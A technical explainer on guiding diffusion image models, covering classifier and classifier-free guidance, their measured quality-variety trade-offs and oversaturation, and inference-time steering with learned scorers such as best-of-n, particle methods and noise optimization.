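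| Image size | BigGAN-deep (a leading GAN) | Diffusion, no guidance | Diffusion, guided | Scale used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 6.02 | 5.91 | 2.97 | 0.5 |
| 256 × 256 | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 | 1 |
| 512 × 512 | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 | 4 |

The middle three columns show FIDs, where lower is better. The diffusion model had a worse FID than the GAN at the two larger sizes without guidance, but a better FID at all three sizes with it.

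FID mixes quality with variety, so Dhariwal and Nichol also measured them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region occupied by real images in a network's feature space, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. At 256 by 256 pixels the results were:

| Diffusion model | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
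|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the class label | none | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Receives the class label | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Receives the class label | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| No label (unconditional) | none | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| No label (unconditional) | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| No label (unconditional) | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

As the guidance scale grows, the class-conditional model's precision rises and its recall falls. At a scale of 10, the model covers about half as much of the variety in the real data as it does without guidance. FID is best at a scale between 0 and 10.

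The unconditional model is more informative because the correct scale under Bayes' rule is exactly 1. At that scale, guidance made the FID worse. The classifier gave the finished images about a 50% chance of belonging to the requested class, but they did not look like that class. At scale 10, the classifier's confidence rose to nearly 100%, requests for corgis produced recognizable corgis, and the FID came close to that of the unguided model with labels. So at least one of the two networks, or the approximation that combines them, was far from exact, and a large scale compensated for the error. Increasing the weight on the reward improved the images in this case, which is the opposite of what happens in reward hacking.

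Dhariwal and Nichol also tried to do without a classifier. They shrank the random noise at each step or enlarged the model's own score, so that the sampler would favor images to which the diffusion model assigns high probability. Even a 2% change made the images smooth and blurry, and larger changes lowered both precision and recall. The improvement from guidance therefore has to come from the classifier.

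### The adversarial objection

Changing an image along a classifier's gradient until the classifier assigns it a chosen class, as in the earlier example of colored static, amounts to an adversarial attack. Ho and Salimans (2022) pointed out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that classifier guidance does something very similar at every denoising step. They asked whether classifier guidance improves the usual quality measures simply because it is adversarial against image classifiers.

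The usual measures, FID and the Inception score, are open to this attack because both use Inception, another image classifier. FID compares Inception's internal features for real and generated images. The Inception score is high when Inception assigns each image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes. Guidance favors images that are easy to classify, and Ho and Salimans note that the Inception score rewards such images by design. In the runs with labels at 256 by 256 pixels, the Inception score rose from 101 without guidance to 187 at scale 1 and 284 at scale 10, although FID was twice as bad at scale 10 as at scale 1. The guiding classifier is a different network from Inception, so an attack on it would also have to work on Inception.

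Ho and Salimans answered their question indirectly by building a guidance method that uses no classifier. It gave a similar trade-off between the two measures, with a best FID of 2.43 on 128 by 128 ImageNet, compared with 2.97 for classifier guidance. High scores are therefore possible without following any classifier's gradient, but it is still unclear how much of the earlier improvement from classifier guidance was real.

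More direct evidence for the objection comes from *GLIDE* (2021), which describes a text-to-image model from OpenAI. The paper compares two kinds of guidance, one that replaces the classifier's gradient with CLIP's and one that uses no external network. CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score, a measure of how well image and prompt match, by much more, but human raters found the images made without it both better and closer to the prompt. The paper suggests that CLIP guidance may have been finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used in the evaluation. This meets at least half of the definition of reward hacking used here, since a network related to the optimized one gave higher scores to images that people liked less. However, because the comparison was between two kinds of guidance, it does not show that CLIP guidance made the images worse than no guidance.

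### Whose gradients can be trusted

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, argue with a short proof that a good classifier need not have good gradients. A classifier computes an output h_i(x) for each class i and converts the outputs to probabilities exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j). Adding the same arbitrary function k(x) to every output changes the gradients of the outputs but not the probabilities, the training loss or the accuracy. The proof does not establish the claim for the gradients used in guidance, because the sampler follows the gradient of log p(y|x), which adding k also leaves unchanged.

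*Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) gives a construction that does apply. Its classifier outputs the true probability multiplied by 1 + sin(n x₁)/n, where x₁ is one coordinate of the image. As n grows, the ripple shrinks toward zero but oscillates faster, so its slope stays about the same size. In a simulation with 50 coordinates, raising n from 10 to 1,000 cut the classifier's KL divergence from the true probabilities from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared error of its gradient stayed at about 0.34. With larger ripples, of height 1/√n, the classifier still became more accurate, but the gradient error grew from about 4 to about 300.

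Sahu and colleagues also prove that if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities, meaning that its first and second derivatives obey the same bounds, then a KL divergence of ε² limits the squared gradient error to roughly d · ε, where d is the number of pixel values. Noise helps because it blurs the boundaries between classes, which makes the true probabilities smooth. The researchers concede that typical deep networks may not meet all of their conditions. To test the effect of smoothness in practice, they trained two classifiers on noisy handwritten digits, one with smooth activation functions and one with kinked ones. The classifiers were almost equally accurate, at 86.7% and 86.1%, but guidance from the smooth one more often produced the requested digit, as judged by a third classifier.

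Kawar and colleagues used adversarial training. They added noise to each training image, attacked the noisy image with up to seven gradient steps, stopping once the classifier mislabeled it, and then trained the classifier to label the attacked image correctly. A classifier with erratic gradients is easy to attack, so this training penalizes such gradients, while ordinary training does not. Kawar and colleagues then used the robust classifier to guide the 128 by 128 diffusion model that Dhariwal and Nichol had released.

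| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary noise-trained classifier, s = 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier, s = 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The robust classifier gives a slightly better FID than the ordinary one and lower recall, but the two rows use different guidance scales. With both classifiers at scale 1, the robust one had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53), so it did more than trade recall for precision.

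Because FID may be unreliable here, the human ratings are stronger evidence. Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs of images, with one image in each pair guided by a robust classifier and the other by an ordinary one. Both images used the same class and the same random noise. People were asked which was more realistic and closer to the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the robust classifier, 32.4% favored the ordinary one, and the rest saw no difference. By majority vote, the robust classifier won 61.5% of the pairs and lost 31.5%. In most of the pairs it lost, the ordinary classifier's image had better lighting, color or focus.

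People modestly prefer images guided by a classifier that resists adversarial attack over images guided by an ordinary one, which supports the view that part of an ordinary classifier's gradient is adversarial noise. However, raters never compared guided images with unguided ones. The difference between the classifiers was clearer when their gradients were used to change photographs directly, without the diffusion model. The ordinary classifier's gradient left much more meaningless noise, while the robust classifier's gradient added recognizable features of the target class. This suggests that the denoiser removes much of the noise that a poor gradient adds.

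Training on noisy images probably gives some of the same protection. *GradCheck* (2024) describes such training as a special type of adversarial training, and Kawar and colleagues cite earlier findings that it makes gradients more meaningful to people, though less so than training against attacks. On this evidence, a classifier trained only on clean images is the least trustworthy guide, even if it classifies those images accurately.

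### Where the method is used now

Classifier-free guidance has mostly replaced classifier guidance for text prompts. A classifier needs labeled images and a fixed list of classes, which Dhariwal and Nichol named as a limitation, and text prompts don't come from a fixed list. Researchers still study and teach classifier guidance. Sahu and colleagues call it a standard technique, and the textbook by Lu (2026) covers both methods. Vaeth and colleagues list applications such as explaining classifiers' decisions and designing proteins and molecules. A separate classifier is convenient for such work because researchers can add a new property without retraining the generator, or target two properties at once by adding their gradients.

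The same loop also works when the external network is not a classifier. An aesthetic or preference scorer can steer the sampler if r(x_t)/β replaces s · log p(y|x_t). Most of these scorers were trained only on finished images, like the classifier that failed within the first quarter of the noise steps. Many also have no upper bound on the reward.

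## Classifier-free guidance

Classifier-free guidance, now standard for text prompts, uses two predictions from the same denoiser and no scorer. Its failures at high guidance scales therefore cannot come from a faulty scorer.

### Two predictions from one network

The only change to ordinary training is that the code replaces an image's prompt c with an empty prompt, ∅, with a fixed probability. The network therefore learns both a conditional prediction, ε_θ(x_t, c), and an unconditional one, ε_θ(x_t, ∅). Ho and Salimans found that dropping the label from 10% or 20% of training examples worked about equally well, while dropping it from 50% was consistently worse. The unconditional task therefore seems to need only a small part of the network's capacity.

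At each sampling step, the sampler runs the denoiser twice and combines the results:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + γ · [ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)]

It then uses ε̂ in place of the usual noise estimate. With a guidance scale of γ = 0, the prompt has no effect, and γ = 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling. Above 1, the rule extrapolates past the conditional prediction. If the unconditional prediction for one pixel value is 0.2 and the conditional one is 0.3, then γ = 7.5 gives 0.95.

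Running the denoiser a second time doubles the compute for each step. When Ho and Salimans halved the number of steps to compensate, their best FID on 128 by 128 ImageNet was 3.02, slightly worse than the 2.97 of classifier guidance.

### The implicit classifier

By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions is a classifier's gradient:

∇ log p(c | x_t) = ∇ log p_t(x_t | c) − ∇ log p_t(x_t) = −[ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)] / √(1 − a_t)

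With exact predictions, the rule is therefore equivalent to guiding the unconditional model with a classifier at scale γ. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) motivates the rule this way. The classifier is implicit, since nobody trains it separately. It handles noisy images because the denoiser does, and it accepts any prompt instead of only a fixed list of classes.

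Real predictions are not exact, and the difference between two network outputs is generally not the gradient of any function. Ho and Salimans correctly conclude that following this difference cannot be a gradient attack on a classifier. But it also lacks a protection that a classifier's reward has, which is that a log-probability cannot exceed zero. Ho and Salimans also warn that a classifier derived from an imperfect generative model is not guaranteed to be accurate.

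The effect of errors is easy to compute. If the conditional prediction is off by e_c and the unconditional one by e_u, the guided prediction is off by

e_c + (γ − 1)(e_c − e_u)

Errors that the two predictions share are not amplified. At γ = 7.5, any difference between their errors counts 6.5 times.

### The intended target

At each noise level, the guided prediction corresponds to the score of p_t(x|c)^γ p_t(x)^(1−γ). This suggests that the finished images should follow

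p_γ(x|c) ∝ p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ) ∝ p(x) p(c|x)^γ

which is the same tilted distribution as for classifier guidance, with β = 1/γ.

For example, suppose that an "image" is a single number, with conditional distribution N(1, 1) and unconditional distribution N(0, 4), where the second number is the variance. At γ = 3, the log of the target density is, up to a constant,

−3(x − 1)²/2 + 2x²/8 = −(x − 1.2)² / (2 · 0.4) + constant

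so the target is Gaussian with mean 1.2 and variance 0.4. Compared with ordinary conditional sampling, its mean is slightly further from zero and it has less than half the variance. For general γ, the mean is 4γ/(3γ + 1) and the variance is 4/(3γ + 1). As γ grows, the target narrows around x = 4/3, the point where the implicit classifier is most confident, and its mean never passes that point.

### What samplers actually produce

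*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) showed that guidance does not in general sample from this target. Its counterexample can be solved exactly and has a conditional distribution of N(0, 1) and an unconditional distribution of N(0, 2), so the target variance is 2/(γ + 1). With exact scores and infinitely small steps, the random DDPM sampler instead gives a variance of (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1), and the deterministic DDIM sampler gives 2^(1−γ). The same method solves the example above.

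| Conditional and unconditional distributions | γ | Target (mean, variance) | Random sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) and N(0, 2) | 3 | 0, 0.50 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.25 |
| N(0, 1) and N(0, 2) | 7 | 0, 0.25 | 0, 0.15 | 0, 0.016 |
| N(1, 1) and N(0, 4) | 3 | 1.20, 0.40 | 1.31, 0.27 | 1.50, 0.06 |

Both samplers produce less variety than the target, and their distributions differ, although they would be the same without guidance. In the last row, the deterministic sampler's mean is 1.5, beyond the point where the implicit classifier's output is highest. No value of γ puts the target's mean there.

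This happens because tilting a distribution and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise and then tilting. A correct sampler for the target in the last row would pull toward 1.2 at every noise level. But with noise of variance t added to both Gaussians, the guided score pulls toward 3(4 + t)/(10 + t), which equals 1.2 at t = 0 and approaches 3 as t grows. The early steps, where the noise is strong, therefore pull much too far, and the later steps only partly correct the error.

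Bradley and Nakkiran also give a positive account of the random sampler. In the limit of small steps, guidance at scale γ is the same as alternating two moves:

1. a deterministic denoising step toward the ordinary conditional distribution p_t(x|c), which they call the predictor;
2. a step of Langevin dynamics, which moves up a score and adds fresh noise, on the sharpened distribution p_t(x|c)^γ′ p_t(x)^(1−γ′) with γ′ = 2γ − 1, which they call the corrector.

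The proof only requires adding the two drifts. Langevin dynamics would sample from the sharpened distribution if it ran long enough at each noise level, but guidance takes only one step per level. On Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), extra Langevin steps tended to improve image quality, while a larger γ tended to improve the match with the prompt. The equivalence does not cover the deterministic sampler, which is more common in practice.

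The tilted distribution has the lowest KL divergence from the prior of any distribution with the same average reward, so a sampler that reaches that reward with a different distribution has a higher KL divergence than necessary. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) confirmed this for a mixture of two Gaussians in the plane. When the guided samples and the tilted distribution matched the condition about equally well, the guided samples had the higher KL divergence from the original data. At γ = 5, some guided samples landed where the data distribution has little probability.

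### Samples at the edge of the data and beyond

Guidance can shift samples even where the reward is constant. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example, in which two classes of data occupy separate regions. Every point in the first region certainly belongs to the first class, so p(c|x) = 1 throughout it, and tilting the first class's distribution by any power of p(c|x) leaves it unchanged. Yet guided samples concentrate toward the side of the region furthest from the other class.

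Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for the deterministic sampler in one dimension with exact scores. If the two classes occupy the intervals [α₁, α₂] and [−α₂, −α₁], samples of the first class concentrate near its outer edge, α₂, as γ grows. Gaussian classes have no outer edge, and for N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), almost all guided samples of the first class exceed √(γ − 1) once γ is large. The peak of the tilted target also moves outward, but only about as fast as ½ log γ.

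With bounded classes and exact scores, samples still end up inside the data's support, the region where the data has nonzero probability, but their paths first go past its edge and return as the noise falls. The denoiser gets little training outside the support, so its average error can be tiny while its predictions there are badly wrong. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any nonzero level of average score error, there are distributions and faulty scores for which strong enough guidance almost always produces samples outside the support. In their construction, the faulty scores cancel the pull back toward the data, so the sample stops moving.

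This result shows that such errors exist, not that every small error has this effect. The scales involved are also far from practical. The classes in the construction are uniform on [1, 2] and [−2, −1], and the sample freezes at ln(γ − 1)/32, which exceeds 2 only if γ is above 10²⁷. In experiments at ordinary scales, on a synthetic two-class problem and on handwritten digits, samples looked best at γ = 4, roughly the largest scale tested at which paths did not swing out and return. On ImageNet, with guidance from a classifier, paths did not swing this way, but pixel values began to leave the valid range of 0 to 255 as the scale grew. The best images came from a scale of 5, the largest tested that kept pixel values in range.

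### The exact distribution and the loss of variety

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the distribution that the deterministic sampler produces when the scores are exact. It is the intended target multiplied by a correction:

p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ) · exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) ∫ g(s)² ‖∇ log p_s(x_s|c) − ∇ log p_s(x_s)‖² ds)

The integral follows the path x_s from noise to the image x, so guidance suppresses images whose paths cross regions where the conditional and unconditional scores disagree strongly. The correction is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1, and its coefficient grows roughly as γ².

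They tested the formula on ten points arranged in a circle. The condition makes four neighboring points twice as likely as the others, and the intended target gives those four equal shares at every γ. In 200,000 guided samples at γ = 9, the two points at the ends of the group almost vanished, and the rarest of the four appeared a tenth as often as the most common. The formula predicted the shares to within about 2%. The scores were exact, so network error cannot explain this imbalance.

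In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) obtained a more explicit result by assuming a simpler structure. They model the images for one prompt as several Gaussian clusters, and the unconditional images as one broad Gaussian with the same covariance as each cluster. They justify the single Gaussian by pointing out that real models produce poor unconditional samples, so the unconditional prediction is probably a coarse approximation.

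In this model, the guided flow would be correct for a stretched distribution, in which each cluster lies γ times as far from the unconditional mean and has γ times the variance. But to produce that distribution, the sampler would have to start from noise with γ times the usual variance. It starts from ordinary noise, so it overproduces images that come from small noise values. Distinctive features are exaggerated, and samples concentrate around the image the sampler would produce from zero noise. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that this concentration is bounded, so some variety remains however large γ is.

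Pfrommer and colleagues checked the direction of the collapse on FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model. They used prompts whose images split almost evenly between two types at guidance scale γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. At each scale, they generated images from 512 starting noises and had a vision-language model sort them by type. Exact zero noise gave badly distorted images for some prompts, so they approximated it with noise stripped of its coarse patterns. As γ rose, the share of images matching the zero-noise image's type grew, but the other type did not disappear. The theory assumes exact predictions and equal covariances, and they call the second assumption unrealistic.

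### The measured trade-off

Ho and Salimans had already seen variety fall as γ rose. These are their results on 128 by 128 ImageNet with 256 sampling steps:

| γ | FID | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance gives the best FID, but by γ = 2 the FID is already worse than without guidance, while the Inception score keeps rising as guidance increases. Later models also benefit from a little guidance. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, guidance at γ = 1.5 improved the FID of DiT-XL/2, a transformer-based diffusion model, from 9.62 to 2.27 on 256 × 256 ImageNet.

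Bradley and Nakkiran suggest two explanations for why guidance helps despite distorting the distribution, and think both probably apply. People may prefer a sharpened distribution to the real one, especially if the training images are cluttered pictures from the web. Guidance may also keep samples near common images, where the network's predictions are most accurate. In a one-dimensional example with a small trained network, unguided samples went wrong mainly in sparse regions, and guidance at γ = 3 avoided most of them. Moderate guidance can therefore bring samples closer to what an error-free model would produce, although strong guidance moves them further away.

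Text-to-image models typically use larger guidance scales. Jiang and Ma used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with eight deterministic steps to generate images for 1,000 captions from the MS-COCO photo dataset. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of effectively different images among 16 generated for one prompt.

| γ | CLIP score | ImageReward | Saturation | FID | Vendi score |
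|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30.15 | −0.50 | 0.21 | 74.4 | 6.5 |
| 7 | 31.29 | −0.10 | 0.26 | 67.7 | 5.4 |
| 11 | 31.38 | −0.03 | 0.32 | 68.7 | 5.2 |
| 15 | 31.29 | −0.06 | 0.38 | 71.6 | 5.3 |
| 23 | 30.64 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 82.3 | 5.7 |
| Real photographs | 30.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | | |

The FIDs are high partly because the sample sizes are small, so they are comparable only with one another. Between γ = 3 and γ = 11, the images match their prompts better and become less varied. Beyond γ = 11, they match their prompts less well. Jiang and Ma attribute the slight recovery in the Vendi score to artifacts, which make bad images differ from one another. From γ = 7 upward, the CLIP score is higher than for the real photographs that the captions describe, but the ImageReward score stays well below that of the photographs. The sampler used only eight steps, and larger guidance scales might work better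 with more steps.

### Oversaturation

The most visible effect of a large γ is garish color. Ho and Salimans noticed it in their samples at γ = 4. In the sweep above, saturation first exceeds that of real photographs between γ = 11 and 15.

*Angle Domain Guidance* (Jin, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces the color distortion at high guidance scales to the magnitude of the sampler's output. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the average length of the latent vector grew with γ, and longer latents decoded to more saturated images. The paper also proves, for a mixture of Gaussians, that guidance moves samples of an outlying class further outward than ordinary conditional sampling from the same starting noise. The proposed remedy rotates the predicted image toward the prompt while limiting its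 length, and it kept colors stable at scales where the standard rule distorted them.

*Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) attributes oversaturation to a build-up of redundant low-frequency signal, meaning broad areas of color and brightness, and reduces it by damping that signal. The two explanations are compatible, since excess color over a large area also lengthens the latent.

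The timing of guidance also matters. In Jiang and Ma's formula, a constant γ gives the noisiest steps, where the sampler determines layout and overall color, about 200 times the weight of the least noisy ones. Jiang and Ma moved guidance to the middle steps while keeping the total the same. At an average γ of 23, saturation fell from 0.47 to 0.33, the level of real photographs, and ImageReward rose from −0.33 to 0.03. Much of the damage at high scales therefore comes from how the sampler applies guidance, not just from requiring a close match with the prompt.

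### Over-optimization without an external reward

Over-optimization can occur without an external reward. Classifier-free guidance uses only the pretrained model, and its reward is that model's own estimate of how well the image fits the prompt. Increasing γ still improves the images at first and then degrades them, much as optimizing too hard against a flawed reward does.

This is not always reward hacking in the strict sense, where the reward rises as quality falls. In the example with two separate classes, the reward is already at its maximum, but guidance still moves the samples. In the Gaussian example, the average sample overshoots the point with the highest reward. The causes are a sampler that does not sample from its target distribution and guidance that amplifies the difference between two imperfect predictions. A search can therefore drift from the pretrained distribution even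 when it is built entirely from the pretrained model's predictions.

External scores often don't reflect the damage. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that raising γ from 5.5 to 20 in SDXL increased the HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIP scores, but not the PickScore or LAION aesthetic scores, despite visible oversaturation and artifacts. The paper attributes this bias to fitting scorers to human choices, which tend to favor vivid colors. In Jiang and Ma's test, however, ImageReward scores fell above γ = 11, so the bias depends on the model and the sampler.

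A held-out scorer is therefore a weak check on any method that also raises the effective guidance scale. *Guidance Matters* measured the effective scale of eight newer guidance methods and compared each with standard classifier-free guidance at the same scale. All eight had lower win rates in this comparison than against standard guidance at its usual scale.

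## Steering a frozen model with a learned score

Classifier-free guidance can only push images toward a closer match with the prompt. To push them toward beauty or human preference, developers need an external scorer, and almost all of these were trained only on finished images. Developers can use a scorer without changing the diffusion model's weights in four main ways: follow its gradient during denoising, pick the highest-scoring of many finished images, discard some partly denoised images and copy others, or adjust the starting noise. How much a flawed scorer can distort the results depends largely on how rare an image the method can reach.

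### Gradients through the predicted image

Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, adapted classifier guidance to networks that have never seen noise. Their method runs the external network on the denoiser's provisional estimate x̂_0, which looks enough like a picture to get useful feedback. It takes a prompt and any differentiable scorer, and repeats four steps:

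1. Run the denoiser on x_t and compute x̂_0.
2. Rate x̂_0, then backpropagate through the scorer and the denoiser to get the gradient of r(x̂_0) with respect to x_t.
3. Subtract a multiple of this gradient from the noise estimate, and take an ordinary sampling step to x_{t−1}.
4. Add noise to return to level t, and repeat the first three steps up to k times before moving on.

Each run outputs one image. With CLIP as the guide and k = 8, Stable Diffusion's images matched their prompts about as well as images made with its ordinary text conditioning. A segmentation network, a face recognizer and an object detector also worked as guides.

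Step 4 repeats the process because the first three steps alone often produced images with obvious artifacts. Strengthening the gradient pushed the image away from natural pictures faster than the denoiser could correct it, and weakening it did not solve the problem. For complex guides, sometimes no strength gave both a realistic image and a good match. Bansal and colleagues also describe a variant that optimizes x̂_0 directly and then converts the change into a new noise estimate. This variant enforces the condition more strongly, but it does not differentiate through the denoiser. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, differentiating through the denoiser kept guidance within the subspace of real images.

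Scoring x̂_0 also biases the search, because x̂_0 is the average of all the clean images that x_t could become. Suppose a noisy image could become a dog facing left or a dog facing right, each scoring 6, but the blurred average of the two scores 3. The sampler then scores the noisy image 3 instead of 6. If a nearby noisy image can only become a dull photograph that scores 4, the sampler correctly scores it 4, and the gradient leads toward the dull photograph.

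If the possible clean images do not differ much, the correct look-ahead value V_t from the tilted distribution is approximately

β V_t ≈ r(x̂_0) + ½ tr(H C) + Var(r) / (2β)

Here C is the covariance of the possible clean images, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the reward at x̂_0, and Var(r) is the variance of the reward over those images. Universal guidance uses only the first term. The other two are largest early in sampling, when the layout of the image is not yet determined. The last one also grows as β shrinks, so the approximation is worst when the optimization is strong.

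In practice, guidance often optimizes the reward too little. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization*, compared three such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The images stayed varied and did well on held-out scorers, but the targeted reward rose little.

A scorer that takes noisy images as input would avoid the blurry prediction. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* builds one by joining the early layers of a diffusion model, which can process noisy images, to the late layers of an existing scorer. Adapting a CLIP model this way took about 10 hours on one GPU, and gradient guidance became 3.7 times faster with half the peak memory. The joined network learns the average reward of the possible images, so it supplies the second term of the formula but not the third.

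The diffusion model's own internal features can be a poor substitute for a scorer. *REPA-G* (Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) steers samples toward the features of a reference photograph. Doing this with an ordinary diffusion model and the full set of features worsened the FID from 45 to 71. The method relies instead on models trained to match the features of a separate vision network.

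### Picking the best of n images

Best-of-n, which outputs the highest-scoring of n independent images, needs no gradient. Let F(s) be the probability that an image from the pretrained model scores at most s. If there are no ties, the winner's distribution is

p_n(x) = n · F(r(x))^(n−1) · p_ref(x)

because any of the n images could be x, and the other n − 1 must score lower. The log ratio between p_n and p_ref is therefore log n + (n − 1) log F(r(x)). For the winner, F(r(x)) is distributed like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, whose logarithm averages −1/n. So

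KL(p_n || p_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ties make the divergence smaller, so in general this is an upper bound. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 3.6 nats for 100 candidates to 8.2 for 10,000.

The formula for p_n gives two stronger guarantees. Since F is never above 1, no image becomes more than n times as probable as it was under the pretrained model. And since p_n depends only on how the scores rank the images, an exploit gains no more by beating good images by a million points than by beating them slightly. Under the tilted distribution, by contrast, a larger score advantage always makes the exploit more probable.

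The earlier three-class example, in which one image in 10,000 is an exploit that scores 10 but deserves a 2, shows the difference:

| n | Share of exploits | Mean score | Mean true quality | Upper bound on KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5.10 | 5.10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 5.66 | 5.65 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 6.04 | 5.96 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 6.38 | 5.62 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.53 | 3.47 | 8.2 |

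With 100 candidates, nearly every winner is a good image, and mean true quality reaches 5.96. Under the tilted distribution, no value of β in this example raises mean true quality above about 5.2. Reward hacking still occurs once n is large enough that the candidates regularly include exploits.

The main drawback of best-of-n is how many samples it needs. If the pretrained model produces a certain kind of image once in a million samples, finding one takes about a million samples, whether the image is excellent or only exploits the reward.

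### Reweighting and resampling partial images

Particle methods try to spend less on images that are going badly. They denoise several images, called particles, side by side, and from time to time drop the unpromising ones and copy the promising ones. In Feynman-Kac (FK) steering, as *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* describes it, each particle takes an ordinary random denoising step and then receives a weight,

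G = exp(V(x_{t−1}) − V(x_t))

where V is an estimate of the look-ahead value, usually r(x̂_0)/β. The next set of particles is a random draw from the current set, with probabilities proportional to the weights. For example, suppose that β = 0.5 and that four particles all had a predicted reward of 5.0 before the step and have 4.8, 5.0, 5.2 and 5.5 after it. Their weights are 0.67, 1, 1.49 and 2.72. The last particle then gets 46% of the draws and the first gets 11%.

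When the weights along a whole path are multiplied together, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving exp(r(x_0)/β) divided by a term for the starting noise. An initial weight removes that term. Errors in the intermediate estimates therefore cancel too, and with enough particles the method samples from the exact tilted distribution. With few particles, a wrong early estimate can eliminate every particle that would have led to a good image, and the remaining particles may all be nearly identical.

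Kim and colleagues designed Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS) to work with few particles. It takes a differentiable reward and starts from N random noises, usually 16. Each denoising step then has three parts:

1. Move each particle with a random denoising step whose mean is shifted along the gradient of r(x̂_0), multiplied by λ/β.
2. Multiply two numbers to get its weight: the exponential of its change in λ r(x̂_0)/β, and the ratio between the probability of this move under the pretrained sampler and its probability under the shifted one.
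3. Resample the particles by weight.

The probability ratio corrects for the gradient's push, so a particle is not favored simply because the gradient moved it somewhere the pretrained model would rarely go. The factor λ rises from 0 to 1 over about the first 90 of 100 steps in the usual setting. This gradual increase, called tempering, limits the reward's influence while x̂_0 is still blurry. In the experiments, 4 or 8 particles with tempering did well on both aesthetic score and ImageReward, while even 32 particles without it had high aesthetic scores but low ImageReward scores.

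Kim and colleagues compared DAS with several methods that change the model's weights, using the LAION aesthetic score and PickScore as targets. Fine-tuning reached high target scores but lost variety and did poorly on the held-out scorers HPSv2 and ImageReward. DAS reached similar or higher target scores while keeping variety and held-out scores up. In a related test, both approaches could query the aesthetic scorer only 1,024 times and had to learn a substitute for it:

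| Method | Aesthetic score (target) | HPSv2 (held out) | ImageReward (held out) | Variety (LPIPS distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (SEIKO-UCB) | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |

The difference in ImageReward is very large even though the aesthetic scores are nearly equal. The LAION predictor ignores the prompt, so the difference probably arose because the fine-tuned images no longer showed what the prompt asked for. However, both held-out scorers were fitted to human choices and can miss the same flaws as the target.

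The paper attributes DAS's success to sampling from the tilted distribution instead of searching for its peak, but this can be only part of the explanation. For the aesthetic score, the team used β = 0.01, at which one extra point multiplies an image's probability by e^100. The exact target would therefore consist almost entirely of the highest-scoring images the model could produce, and 16 particles are very unlikely to find those. The small search may provide some of the protection against over-optimization. In a separate test with PickScore as the target, though, the held-out HPSv2 score was still improving at 128 particles, so any decline would begin only with more particles.

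Researchers are still developing particle methods. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) keeps the same tilted target and also applies it to diffusion language models.

### Optimizing the starting noise

A deterministic sampler turns each starting noise z into one finished image, G(z), so one can leave the denoising steps alone and improve the noise by gradient ascent:

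z ← z + η ∇_z r(G(z))

The inputs are a differentiable reward and a random noise sample z, and the output is the image generated from the last or best z. Each update to z backpropagates through the whole sampler, which takes a lot of memory if there are many steps. DOODL, a 2023 method, uses an invertible sampler so that it can recompute intermediate images instead of storing them. ReNO works with one-step models. *CARINOX* (2025) points out that the gradient reaches the noise in these models without degrading.

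Noise optimization can find images that best-of-n would almost never sample, which also makes it more prone to reward hacking. The usual safeguard is to keep the noise z plausible as a draw from the Gaussian. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (DNO, 2024) penalizes noise outside the Gaussian's high-probability region. This seems sensible because the model was trained to turn plausible noise into pictures.

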